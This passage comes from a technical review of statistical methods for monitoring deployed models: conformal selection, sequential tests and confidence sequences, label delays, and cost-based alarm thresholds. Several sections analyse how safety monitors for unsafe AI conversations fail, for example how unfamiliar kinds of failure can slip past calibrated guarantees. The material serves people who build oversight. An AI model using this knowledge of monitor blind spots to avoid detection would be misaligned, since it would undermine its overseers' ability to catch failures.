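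Later work has used the method for other decisions. *Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (2025) uses it to decide when a small model can answer in place of a larger one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, use it to select AI-generated labels that are safe to use without human checking. With a 5% limit on wrong labels, 4.7% of the labels they accepted on difficult mathematics problems were wrong, compared with 11.3% for an existing method. On another set of mathematics problems, they accepted 95% of the correct labels, while the best alternative procedure accepted 43%.

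Researchers can easily arrange exchangeability for this task by drawing the calibration set at random from the collection they want to label. Operators of a deployed model usually have to calibrate on past cases and hope that future ones are similar.

### When bad cases become more common

Conformal selection can exceed its limit even if the bad cases themselves stay the same. In the example, the operators could have compared the new answers only with the 20 wrong ones, using the p-values with a denominator of 21. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the 10% level would then have accepted none of the new answers. Dividing by 100 instead makes the p-values smaller, which has the same effect as keeping 21 and raising the level to 10% × 100/21, or about 48%.

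A level of 48% is safe if about a fifth of the new answers are wrong, as in the labelled data. The procedure limits the false discovery rate to its level multiplied by the share of wrong answers in the batch, which here is just under 10%. If the share of wrong answers rises to 80%, the limit rises to 38%. Huang and colleagues make the same adjustment explicitly, so their guarantee also assumes that the error rate has not changed.

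*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) proves that in large samples the false discovery rate can approach 40% after such a rise in the share of bad cases. In one simulation, that share was 20% in the calibration data and 80% in the new data. Conformal selection accepted 95% of the good cases, but 30% of the cases it accepted were bad, three times the nominal limit. When it was calibrated only on bad cases, 4% of the cases it accepted were bad, but it accepted only 63% of the good cases.

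Calibrating only on bad cases removes the dependence on how common they are, but it still requires their scores to have the same distribution as before. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its limits hold when the proportions of two classes change, as long as the distribution within each class stays the same.

### When the cases themselves change

Past labels may also come from an unrepresentative group. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give the example of a college that knows the results of only the students it admitted. They correct for this with importance weighting. The weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence that the usual Benjamini-Hochberg proof requires, so Jin and Candès developed a different selection procedure.

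The limit on the false discovery rate holds if the shift depends only on the observed inputs and the weights are known. Each weight is the ratio of an input's density in the new data to its density in the calibration data, so weighting cannot help with inputs that could not have appeared in the calibration data.

Another solution is to label a random sample of current cases. Choi tested this on molecules, counting those that dissolve well in water as good cases. When the old bad examples were unrepresentative, calibrating on them gave a false discovery rate of 21% instead of the nominal 10%. Calibrating on 100 fresh labels reduced it to 3%, but the procedure then found only 7% of the soluble molecules. With 500 fresh labels, it found 14%.

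Adding the old bad examples to a fresh sample can increase power if they are still representative. Choi derives a correction that restores the limit when they might not be. However, the corrected procedure never accepts a case that the fresh sample alone would have rejected, so the old examples no longer help.

### Unfamiliar kinds of failure

The most serious problem is that there are no examples of a new kind of failure to calibrate on. Suppose 10% of bad cases are of a new kind that always scores higher than the familiar ones. A test calibrated to accept 5% of familiar bad cases would accept 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5% of all bad cases. If all the bad cases were of the new kind, it would accept all of them. The reversed guarantee is therefore weakest against unforeseen failures, where operators need it most.

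The false discovery rate can be even more sensitive. Choi considers a procedure with a 10% limit on this rate, calibrated on 999 bad cases and applied to 2,000 new cases, of which about 80% are bad. Suppose 1.5% of the bad cases, or about 24, outscore every calibration case, and the score ranks all the good cases last. The procedure can accept as few as 20 cases, so these bad cases are enough to trigger a selection, and any selection contains only bad cases. The procedure makes a selection at least 82% of the time, so its false discovery rate is at least 82%.

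More calibration data can make this worse. With only 199 bad cases, the procedure would accept either no cases or at least 100, so 24 unfamiliar failures alone could not trigger a selection.

This example is a worst case, but Feng and colleagues' guard model also did far worse on some unfamiliar failures than on familiar ones.

Fresh labels help once a new kind of failure has appeared, if labellers can recognise it, but they cannot cover a failure that first appears after calibration. Operators could also refuse to certify any input that an outlier test flags, but an unflagged input may still be unfamiliar.

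### Using bad examples without reversing the null

Labelled outliers can also make a standard outlier test more powerful. In *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) keep the null hypothesis that a new input is ordinary. They calculate two preliminary p-values. The first, u₀, is small if the input looks unusual compared with ordinary inputs, and the second, u₁, is small if it looks unusual compared with known outliers. They combine the two in the ratio u₀/u₁, and a lower ratio is stronger evidence that the input is an outlier.

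Suppose two inputs both have a u₀ of 6%, so neither would trigger an alarm at the 5% level. The first resembles the known outliers and has a u₁ of 60%, so its ratio u₀/u₁ is 0.1. The second does not resemble them and has a u₁ of 2%, so its ratio is 3. The test calculates the same ratio for held-out ordinary inputs and ranks each new input among them to get a final p-value. The first input may now trigger an alarm.

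Labelled outliers can also show that a score rates outliers as less extreme than ordinary inputs. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations, this left the standard tests, which use only ordinary inputs, with almost no power. Their method used the labelled outliers to detect the problem and reverse the score.

The final p-value is valid if a new ordinary input is exchangeable with the held-out ordinary ones, whatever the outliers are like. The p-value u₁ for the reversed null is valid only if future outliers are exchangeable with the known ones. Unrepresentative known outliers can therefore make the integrative test miss more shifts, but they cannot raise its false alarm rate above 5%. If operators certified inputs using u₁ alone, such outliers could lead to false certificates.

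## Testing again and again on live data

A 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test, but a deployed monitor runs many. If a test at the 5% level runs every day on new, independent data from an unchanged distribution, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and a year of testing produces about 18 false alarms on average. The probability is the same for 30 independent tests run on one day. For hospitals that monitor many features, subgroups and metrics at once, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends methods that control the false discovery rate as the tests accumulate.

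If the monitor adds each new case to the old ones and tests them all again, the daily tests are not independent, but false alarms still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary 90% lower confidence bound on a mean. At any one sample size, the bound was above the true mean in no more than about 10% of runs, as intended. When they recalculated the bound as the sample grew to 1,000, the share of runs in which it had been above the true mean at least once soon passed 10%.

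### Two ways to limit false alarms

The stricter remedy limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The simplest way is to apply the Bonferroni correction to the daily tests. Suppose the classifier with a 10% error rate receives 100 new labelled cases a day for 30 days. Each daily test then has a level of 0.17% and raises an alarm at 21 errors instead of 16. If the error rate rises to 15%, the correction lowers the chance of detecting this on a given day from 43% to 7% and lengthens the average wait for an alarm from about 2 days to 15.

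If testing has no end date, the daily significance levels have to keep shrinking. On one schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider, the level on day 30 would be about 0.003%. They show that such corrections waste power when successive tests share most of their data. Even an efficient method of this kind limits only false alarms, and it may miss a real shift for a long time.

The other remedy allows false alarms but sets the average time until one occurs, called the average run length. The aim is then to minimise the detection delay, the time between a shift and the alarm.

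The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, it adds log(0.15/0.10) = 0.405 to a running total for every error and log(0.85/0.90) = −0.057 for every correct answer. If the total falls below zero, CUSUM resets it to zero. At a 10% error rate, the total tends to fall, so it stays near zero most of the time. At 15%, it rises by an average of 0.0122 per case.

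Raising an alarm when the total reaches log(10,000), or 9.2, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 cases before a false alarm. After a shift to 15%, the total takes roughly 750 cases to climb from zero to 9.2. Raising the guaranteed average to 100,000 cases would add only about 190 cases to this delay.

A long average run length does not prevent early false alarms. If the average is exactly 10,000 cases, the chance of a false alarm in the first 3,000 is about 26%. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated a procedure closely related to CUSUM, with a target average run length of one million observations. False alarms took 1.125 million observations on average, but a quarter of them came before 320,000.

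The delay also depends on the shift. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that standard CUSUM makes strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. The CUSUM in the example assumes an error rate of 10% before the change and 15% after it. If the rate rises only to 12%, the running total still tends to fall, so an alarm requires an unlucky run of errors.

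### Betting against the null

A more efficient way to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm is to treat the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with capital of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis on every case, at odds that would be fair if the null were true. The capital is then a test martingale, meaning that under the null its expected value after the next bet equals its current value.

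For the null that the error rate is 10%, the tester could multiply the capital by 1.5 after each error and by 0.944 after each correct answer. The average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so the tester cannot expect to gain. If the error rate is below 10%, the tester expects to lose. A run of ten cases might look like this:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
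| Correct? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capital | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

Under the null, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c (Ville's inequality). If the tester stops betting once the capital reaches 20, the expected capital still cannot exceed 1, because the bets are fair. The probability of having 20 or more therefore cannot exceed 1/20. An alarm at 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, even if the tester checks after every case.

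With this freedom, it takes more errors to raise an alarm. In a single test of 100 cases, 16 errors are enough, but they would leave the tester with a capital of only 5.4. Reaching 20 by the hundredth case takes 19 errors.

The logarithms of the two multipliers are the scores that CUSUM adds up. If the error rate is 15% from the start, the capital reaches 20 after roughly 250 cases. But if the rate stays at 10% for the first 1,000 cases, the capital typically falls to about 0.00002, and the tester then needs about 1,100 cases at 15% to reach 20. In Vovk and colleagues' simulation of a million observations with no shift, the median final capital was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

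CUSUM avoids this problem by dividing the current capital by its lowest past value, as if the tester had started betting at the best moment. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a related method that Vovk and colleagues simulated, starts a new bet of 1 unit at every step and adds up the capital from all the bets. If nothing changes, the expected total after n steps is n, because the tester has put in n units and the bets are fair. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches c, a false alarm therefore takes at least c steps on average.

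A poorly chosen bet can make the test useless, because the evidence may fail to grow even when the null is false (*Bayes, E-values and Testing*, 2026). For instance, the bets above tend to lose money at an error rate of 12%, even though that rate exceeds 10%. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) adjust each stake to the mean and variance of past losses. The bets remain fair because each stake depends only on earlier cases.

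### Tracking a model's risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply sequential testing to harmful shifts. Their null hypothesis is that the model's risk, or expected loss, has risen by no more than a tolerance. They use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that update as data arrive. The probability that every interval in the series contains the true value is, say, 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees that probability at only one sample size.

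The method calculates an upper bound on the risk in the reference data and updates a lower bound on the deployment risk as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Uncertainty about the reference risk also makes alarms harder to trigger. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 reference cases and a tolerance of five percentage points. The upper bound on the reference risk was about 2.5 points above the measured value, so the lower bound on the deployment risk had to be about 7.5 points above the measured value to raise an alarm.

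They also tested a digit classifier on corrupted images, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. The only corruption that consistently triggered an alarm was moving the digits within the image, which is arguably the mildest one to a person. For a second model, which gives a set of possible labels for each photograph, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm. The method distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones, but the corruption in these image experiments was present from the start, which makes detection easier.

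If the risk can change over time, their null hypothesis concerns the running risk, the average since monitoring began. This average can hide a recent change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%. The running risk passes 15% only after another 1,000 cases, so a monitor with a 15% threshold would have to wait that long even if its risk estimates were exact.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* shows a similar delay for a language model that began receiving harder questions at step 200. The running risk passed its limit at step 280, but the monitor, which combined a few true labels with many labels from another model, raised its alarm at about step 500. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the weakest and step 450 with the strongest.

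Timans and colleagues test the current risk instead. Their null is that the risk has stayed at or below the limit at every step, so a long period below the limit cannot offset a later violation. They prove that the test will eventually raise an alarm if the risk rises above the limit and stays there. But a long period below the limit still slows detection, because it reduces the tester's capital. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in loss is larger.

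None of these methods sets a limit on missed shifts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) lets users limit the probability that the monitor never raises an alarm during an unsafe sequence. When this limit was low, the false alarm rate was high. Setting the threshold requires examples of unsafe sequences, so the guarantee may not cover new kinds of failure.

### Conformal test martingales

Vovk and colleagues test the null hypothesis of no change by testing whether the data are exchangeable. They rank each new observation among the earlier ones to get a conformal p-value. With random tie-breaking, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed if the data are exchangeable. The tester bets that they will be unusually low or high. For example, a bet on low values multiplies the tester's capital by 1.5 − p for each p-value p, and this factor averages 1 under the null.

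In one experiment, models trained to predict the quality of white wines were switched to red wines. The alarm was set to go off when the test's capital reached 100. With p-values based on the rank of the signed prediction error, the median delay was 55 red wines for a neural network and 156 for a support vector model. Ignoring the sign of the error increased the support vector model's median delay to 720, and at least a quarter of runs raised no alarm within the 1,000 red wines. The shortest delay, 29 wines, came from a score that ignored quality and measured only each wine's distance from the nearest training example, but that score would also respond to harmless changes in the wines.

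Shifted data can eventually stop looking unusual because they become part of the comparison set. In some runs, the capital stopped growing as red wine became what Vovk and colleagues call the "new normal". Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that in the extreme case where every observation comes from the shifted distribution, the data are exchangeable and there is nothing to detect, however badly the model performs. Vovk and colleagues avoid this by starting with reference data. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, slow harmful drift and slow harmless drift produced similar results.

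*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid alarms about mild changes in the inputs. Alongside the main martingale, it runs a second one that monitors only the inputs. When the second martingale detects a change, WATCH reweights the earlier data to resemble the new inputs before calculating p-values. The null hypothesis is then that the relationship between inputs and labels is unchanged and the weights are correct. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is a change in that relationship. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work.

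In one test on medical spending data, a shift in the inputs made the model's prediction intervals more reliable. The ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods on harmful changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. The table gives the average detection delay, in observations.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Podkopaev–Ramdas, same limit | WATCH, average run length 20,000 | Podkopaev–Ramdas, same run length |
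|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the stricter limit, but its advantage was much smaller with a fixed average run length, and it disappeared on the bike data. The methods also test different null hypotheses. WATCH can raise an alarm for a change that does not increase the risk, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods are designed not to raise alarms for such changes.

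Prinster and colleagues later corrected their main theorem, which had omitted the assumption that new data can depend on which values came before but not on their order. They report that the null hypothesis in their experiments satisfies this assumption.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors whether a credit model still separates risky borrowers from safe ones, given the number of defaults each month. A general rise in defaults therefore does not trigger an alarm by itself.

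### Sequential monitoring without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's error on each input. They use labelled reference data to choose a threshold that separates large errors from small ones, then monitor the share of deployment inputs whose estimated error is above it. The second model does not have to estimate errors accurately, as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones.

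The false alarm guarantee assumes that small errors are wrongly flagged as large no more often in deployment than in the reference data. Operators cannot check this without labels. Like the suitability filter, the method can miss a change in the correct answers if the inputs stay the same.

On artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful cases, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from other states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been small. Averaging the estimated errors detected only 1% of harmful shifts in the census data.

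### One interval for both nulls

A confidence sequence can test the no-change null and the reversed null together. The monitor raises an alarm if the whole interval is above the limit, issues a certificate if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise leaves the result undecided. With probability at least 95%, the interval contains the true risk at every step, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm or issuing a false certificate is at most 5% in total.

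The classifier example shows how this works if the error rate is constant. The tester divides the starting capital evenly among bets on every possible error rate. After t cases, this strategy gives each possible number of errors, from 0 to t, a probability of 1/(t + 1). The capital against a particular error rate is 1/(t + 1) divided by the probability of the observed count at that rate. The interval contains every rate against which the capital is below 20. For a limit of 15%, the results might be:

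| Labelled cases | Errors | 95% confidence sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2.9% to 22.8% | Undecided |
| 500 | 50 | 5.9% to 15.5% | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 100 | 6.9% to 13.8% | Certificate |
| 1,000 | 200 | 15.7% to 24.8% | Alarm |

With 100 cases, a certificate requires 4 errors or fewer and an alarm requires 28 or more. The corresponding one-off tests require 8 or fewer and 22 or more. The undecided range is wider because the guarantee covers both kinds of mistake and holds at every sample size.

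*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) uses a similar strategy to certify model updates. Operators state which inputs an update should affect, run the old and new versions side by side, and count changes on other inputs. If they find none, they need 451 inputs to certify at the 5% level that the rate of such changes is at most 2%. No valid method could do this with fewer than 149. The paper's method needs more because the rate isn't known in advance. A tester who bet everything on there being no changes would need only 149, even when checking continuously, but would lose all the capital on the first change.

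### Why certificates expire

A test on data up to today cannot certify that a model will perform well tomorrow without an assumption about how the distribution might change. Suppose two deployments are identical until tonight, when the model's performance collapses in one and stays the same in the other. The data up to today have the same distribution in both, so the test will certify both equally often. If it certifies the deployment that is about to fail no more than 5% of the time, the same limit applies to the other.

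Timans and colleagues reverse the null for a distribution that never changes. A certificate then remains valid indefinitely, and more data can only add to the settings that the test has found safe. They do not offer this guarantee for data that may shift. A correct alarm remains correct even if the data shift, because the model's later recovery does not change the fact that the risk once exceeded the limit.

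A certificate can be extended to future data by assuming a limit on change, though today's data cannot establish that limit. For example, if the current error rate is below 13.8% and can rise by at most one percentage point a week, it will stay below 15% for about eight days. *Where Did the Update Go?* instead assumes a limit on how much more common any kind of input can become. If no kind can become more than twice as common, a certified rate of 2% can rise to at most 4% after the shift.

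The model itself can also change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated an audit of bias in how language models assess funding pitches. A model still available under its original name showed about four-fifths of the original bias, and the effect differed in its successors. The paper argues that providers should announce model changes and that each change should trigger a new audit, since a fixed schedule can leave users relying on results for a model that no longer exists.

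Another solution is to make a narrower claim. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) divides deployment into periods and uses newly labelled data to certify each one. Its guarantee assumes the distribution of scores stays the same within each period. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) certifies only the average risk in the current window of cases. Operators can decide as results arrive how many cases to label, provided they select them from the window at random.

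*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which is about certifying that an update has not made a model worse, compares a running average with a sliding window. Under smooth drift, the confidence sequence for the whole history failed to contain its moving target in 6.3% of runs, and restarting it on a sliding window reduced this to 0.01%. Under sudden bursts, restarting reduced failures from 15.6% to 6.5%. A window gives more current results but uses less data.

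### Slow drift and late labels

Slow drift lengthens the undecided period because the risk stays close to the limit for a long time. Suppose the error rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point every 1,000 cases. The current rate passes 15% after 5,000 cases, but the running average does not pass 15% until 10,000 cases, when the current rate is 20%.

A window of the latest 1,000 cases follows the current rate more closely, but it must contain about 193 errors before its interval is entirely above 15%. The expected count reaches 193 roughly 4,800 cases after the true rate passes the limit, and correcting for repeated windows would require more errors. The cases in a shorter window would be more recent, but its interval would be wider.

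*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reports an experiment that gradually added noise to photographs. The risk passed its limit at step 600, and a monitor with one labelled image per step raised an alarm at about step 800. When it also had 15 unlabelled images per step, it raised the alarm at about step 760. A monitor without labels never raised an alarm. These delays occurred even though the false alarm limit was 25%, much looser than the usual 5%.

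Late labels delay the alarm further. Suppose a model handles 100 cases a day and its error rate is 20% from the start. The confidence sequence needs about 700 labelled cases to show that the rate is above 15%, which takes 7 days if labels arrive immediately. If a correct diagnosis takes 60 days to confirm, the alarm comes after about 67 days. A certificate is also 60 days out of date when it is issued, and 6,000 newer cases are still waiting for labels.

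Labels that arrive early may also be unrepresentative, for example if doctors confirm severe cases first. Operators can avoid this bias by selecting cases at random and waiting for all their labels, but this lengthens the undecided period.

If operators require a certificate of safety to keep a model running, they may have to take a good model out of service when the test stays undecided for a long time. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) notes that a wide upper bound on risk can trigger a switch to a fallback system even when the actual risk is at a safe level.

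## Weighing false alarms against missed shifts

Taking a good model out of service because a test is inconclusive is harmful, and so is leaving a bad one running. If operators can quantify both harms and the probability of a shift, they can calculate when to raise an alarm.

### The cost-based rule

Let π be the probability, before the operators see the new data, that there has been a shift. For any data x, let q(x) be the probability of seeing x if there has been a shift, and p(x) the probability if there has not. By Bayes's theorem, the probabilities of a shift and of no shift, given x, are proportional to π × q(x) and (1 − π) × p(x).

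An alarm is a mistake only if there has been no shift, so its expected cost is proportional to C_false × (1 − π) × p(x), where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Silence is a mistake only if there has been a shift, so its expected cost is proportional to C_miss × π × q(x). Raising an alarm is therefore cheaper when

q(x)/p(x) > (C_false × (1 − π)) / (C_miss × π).

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data support a shift. The rule requires less evidence when shifts are common or when missing one does serious harm.

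An equivalent rule is to raise an alarm when the probability of a shift, given the data, is above C_false/(C_false + C_miss). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses this rule to decide which computer security alerts to investigate. Its method also escalates very uncertain alerts whose probability is slightly below the threshold. But a well-calibrated probability already reflects the uncertainty, so escalating these alerts amounts to using a larger C_miss than the stated one.

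*Removable Defects* (2026) credits the rule to Chow, who studied classifiers that can decline to answer. The paper concludes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". If missed shifts become more harmful relative to false alarms, the same detector should raise alarms on weaker evidence.

The paper also argues that the evidence needed grows slowly with the stakes. If the false alarm rate stays fixed, the miss rate of the best test falls exponentially as data accumulate. In the running example of a classifier whose error rate may have risen from 10% to 15%, about 211 more labelled cases eventually cut the miss rate tenfold. A miss that is ten times as harmful therefore requires a fixed number of extra cases rather than ten times as many. This applies to a batch, where every case is evidence about the same shift, but not to a single suspicious input, which cannot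 be sampled again.

Operators rarely know the quantities in the rule. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* notes that reliable prior probabilities are seldom available in clinics. The likelihood ratio also requires q, which may be unknown if nobody has seen the shift before. Researchers often have to assume how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In its anomaly detection experiments, *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) assumes a miss is 100 times as bad.

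### What a conventional level implies

Operators can fix the level at 5% without estimating how harmful each kind of error is or how likely a shift is, which is much of the appeal. But any threshold is optimal only for some combinations of these values, and operators can work out which ones.

Suppose the classifier's error rate is either 10% or 15%, with a one in ten chance that it has risen to 15%. With 100 labelled cases, the 5% test raises an alarm at 16 or more errors. A count of 16 is 5.4 times as likely at an error rate of 15% as at 10%, while a count of 15 is only 3.4 times as likely. This threshold therefore minimises the expected cost only if a miss costs between 1.7 and 2.6 times as much as a false alarm. If the chance of a rise is one in a hundred, a miss must cost between 18 and 29 times as much.

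Starting from the costs can give very different thresholds. These are the best ones for 100 cases when the probability of degradation is one in ten:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Alarm at | False alarms at a 10% error rate | Misses at a 15% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 errors or more | 1% | 76% |
| 9 times | 13 errors or more | 20% | 25% |
| 100 times | 8 errors or more | 79% | 1% |

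The relative weight that a fixed level implies for misses and false alarms also changes with the sample size. With 2,000 cases, the 5% test raises an alarm at 223 errors. That count is about 70,000 times as likely at an error rate of 10% as at 15%, so if these were the only possibilities, the alarm would make sense only if a miss were over 600,000 times as bad as a false alarm. This happens because, at a fixed level, extra data reduces the rate of misses but not the rate of false alarms.

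### When bad cases are rare

The prior probability matters most when bad cases are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, of which one in 1,000 is unsafe. It flags 1% of the safe conversations and catches 39% of the unsafe ones, about the average that Feng and colleagues' combined monitor achieved on unfamiliar failures.

The monitor catches 390 of the 1,000 unsafe conversations and misses 610. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only 3.8% of its alarms are correct. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes 865 hours.

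Compared with having no monitor, the operators avoid 390 misses at the price of 9,990 false alarms. The monitor is worth using if a miss costs more than 9,990/390, or about 26, times as much as a false alarm. This break-even ratio depends heavily on how common unsafe conversations are:

| Unsafe conversations | Caught per million | False alarms per million | Correct alarms | Break-even cost ratio |
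|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,900 | 9,900 | 28% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 390 | 9,990 | 3.8% | 26 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% | 2,600 |

A monitor can be worth using even when making it more sensitive is not. When Feng and colleagues doubled the false alarm limit from 1% to 2%, their guard model's average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. If one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, the higher limit would catch 53 more unsafe conversations per million conversations and add 9,990 false alarms. The change would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 188 times as bad as a false alarm. *Early Classification of Time Series* assumes a miss is 100 times as bad, and at that ratio the operators should use the monitor but keep the 1% limit.

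The relative costs of false alarms and misses can also determine which detector is best. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) compares methods for detecting faults in machines for which no fault data exist. One method, ADANN, has a lower expected cost than another, DANN, if a false alarm costs more than about a third as much as a missed fault. Otherwise, DANN is the better choice.

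The paper's cost model adds a cost for every time window that a detector gets wrong, but the paper points out that real maintenance costs depend on when the first alarm comes and whether repeated alarms about the same fault add any cost. The same is true of shift monitors, since ten alarms about one broken sensor may cost little more than one, and an alarm that comes a month late may be little better than a missed shift.

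*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, finds that for eight of nine kinds of anomaly, the detector with the best AUROC also raises the fewest false alarms at a 95% detection rate. The paper advises operators to decide whether they care most about ranking, false alarms or speed before choosing a detector.

### The case for limiting false alarms

Kamulete, who developed the D-SOS test, argues that a test should raise an alarm only when a shift calls for intervention. Kamulete says practitioners distrust tests for equal distributions because these tests raise alarms over negligible differences, and quotes Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), who found such tests too sensitive for the amounts of data in machine-learning pipelines and looked for other ways to measure change. Retraining a model after a benign shift is also expensive and does not improve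 the model.

These are strong reasons not to test for exact equality on large samples, but weaker reasons to tolerate missed shifts, because allowing a margin of difference would remove most of the unwanted alarms without making the test less sensitive to large shifts.

A more general argument is that people stop responding when they receive too many alarms, so false alarms can cause misses. This effect is called alarm fatigue. Suppose staff act on half of a monitor's alarms, whether or not they are correct. With the monitor that flags 390 unsafe conversations, they would then act on only 195 of them. Raising the guard model's detection rate from 38.8% to 44.1% would help only if staff still acted on at least 44% of alarms after false alarms doubled.

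### Evidence on alarm fatigue

Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital about pop-up alerts in its electronic records. They cite earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts. In one large health system, 53,106 such alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, which suggests staff dismissed many of them almost immediately.

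The clinicians described alarm fatigue, but they accepted false alarms about serious dangers and wanted less sensitive alerts only for minor ones. This preference can be hard to apply, as with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians felt that sepsis alerts should miss few cases, but they also gave them as an example of unhelpful alerts. One clinician couldn't recall ever catching a new case because of a sepsis alert.

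Khan and Schnipper also interviewed members of the committees that approve new alerts. They described a strong preference for alerting too often over alerting too rarely. They worried about patient safety incidents, citations from the hospital's accreditor, and clinicians missing something without a pop-up. A missed case can be traced to the committee's decision, while clinicians are the ones interrupted by unnecessary alerts. The people who set an alarm threshold may therefore set it lower than they would if they had to answer the alarms.

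Reviews of other monitoring systems have found similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from devices worn by patients. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. In some hospitals, staff ignored or deliberately switched off alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient.

A high rate of ignored alerts does not by itself prove that clinicians are too tired to judge them. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that staff may override an alert because it repeats an earlier one, because they already know about the exception, or because they have a sound clinical reason. These overrides are evidence that the alert was unnecessary.

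There is less evidence about AI. Experts interviewed for *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* warned that false alarms could lead staff to ignore alerts, but one of them said this was a problem with hospital software in general, "regardless of artificial intelligence". Alarm fatigue may also be less of a problem for shift monitors, because an engineering team that gets one false alarm a month can investigate it properly, while a nurse may get dozens of alerts in a workday. It is a greater concern for monitors that judge every input or conversation separately.

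### The case for limiting misses

The argument for treating missed shifts as worse than false alarms is strongest when the harm is grave or irreversible. Operators can count the losses and adjust the threshold if a bad recommendation loses a shop one sale, but they can't learn the right threshold by trial and error if one missed failure can kill someone. Nalisnick and colleagues prefer a reversed null in safety-critical applications, which fits this argument.

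*Removable Defects* argues that the threshold should become more cautious as the worst possible loss grows. With an imperfect detector, however, a more cautious threshold soon stops being enough. In the example with one unsafe conversation in 1,000, the monitor passes 989,010 safe conversations and 610 unsafe ones. If a miss does more than about 1,600 times as much harm as a false alarm (989,010/610), treating every conversation as unsafe does less harm overall than relying on the monitor.

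The monitor is therefore worth using only when the cost ratio is between about 26 and 1,600. At lower ratios, operators should do without the monitor. At higher ratios, they should check every conversation or not run the model at all, unless they can find a better detector. These limits apply to a monitor with a single fixed threshold. A more sensitive threshold could extend the range, but only if the extra alarms caught enough of the remaining failures.

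The common defence of imperfect monitors, that catching some failures is better than catching none, holds if the model would run with or without the monitor. If operators would have kept the model out of service without the monitor, then by the same calculation they accept 610 misses that they could have avoided.

### What happens after an alarm

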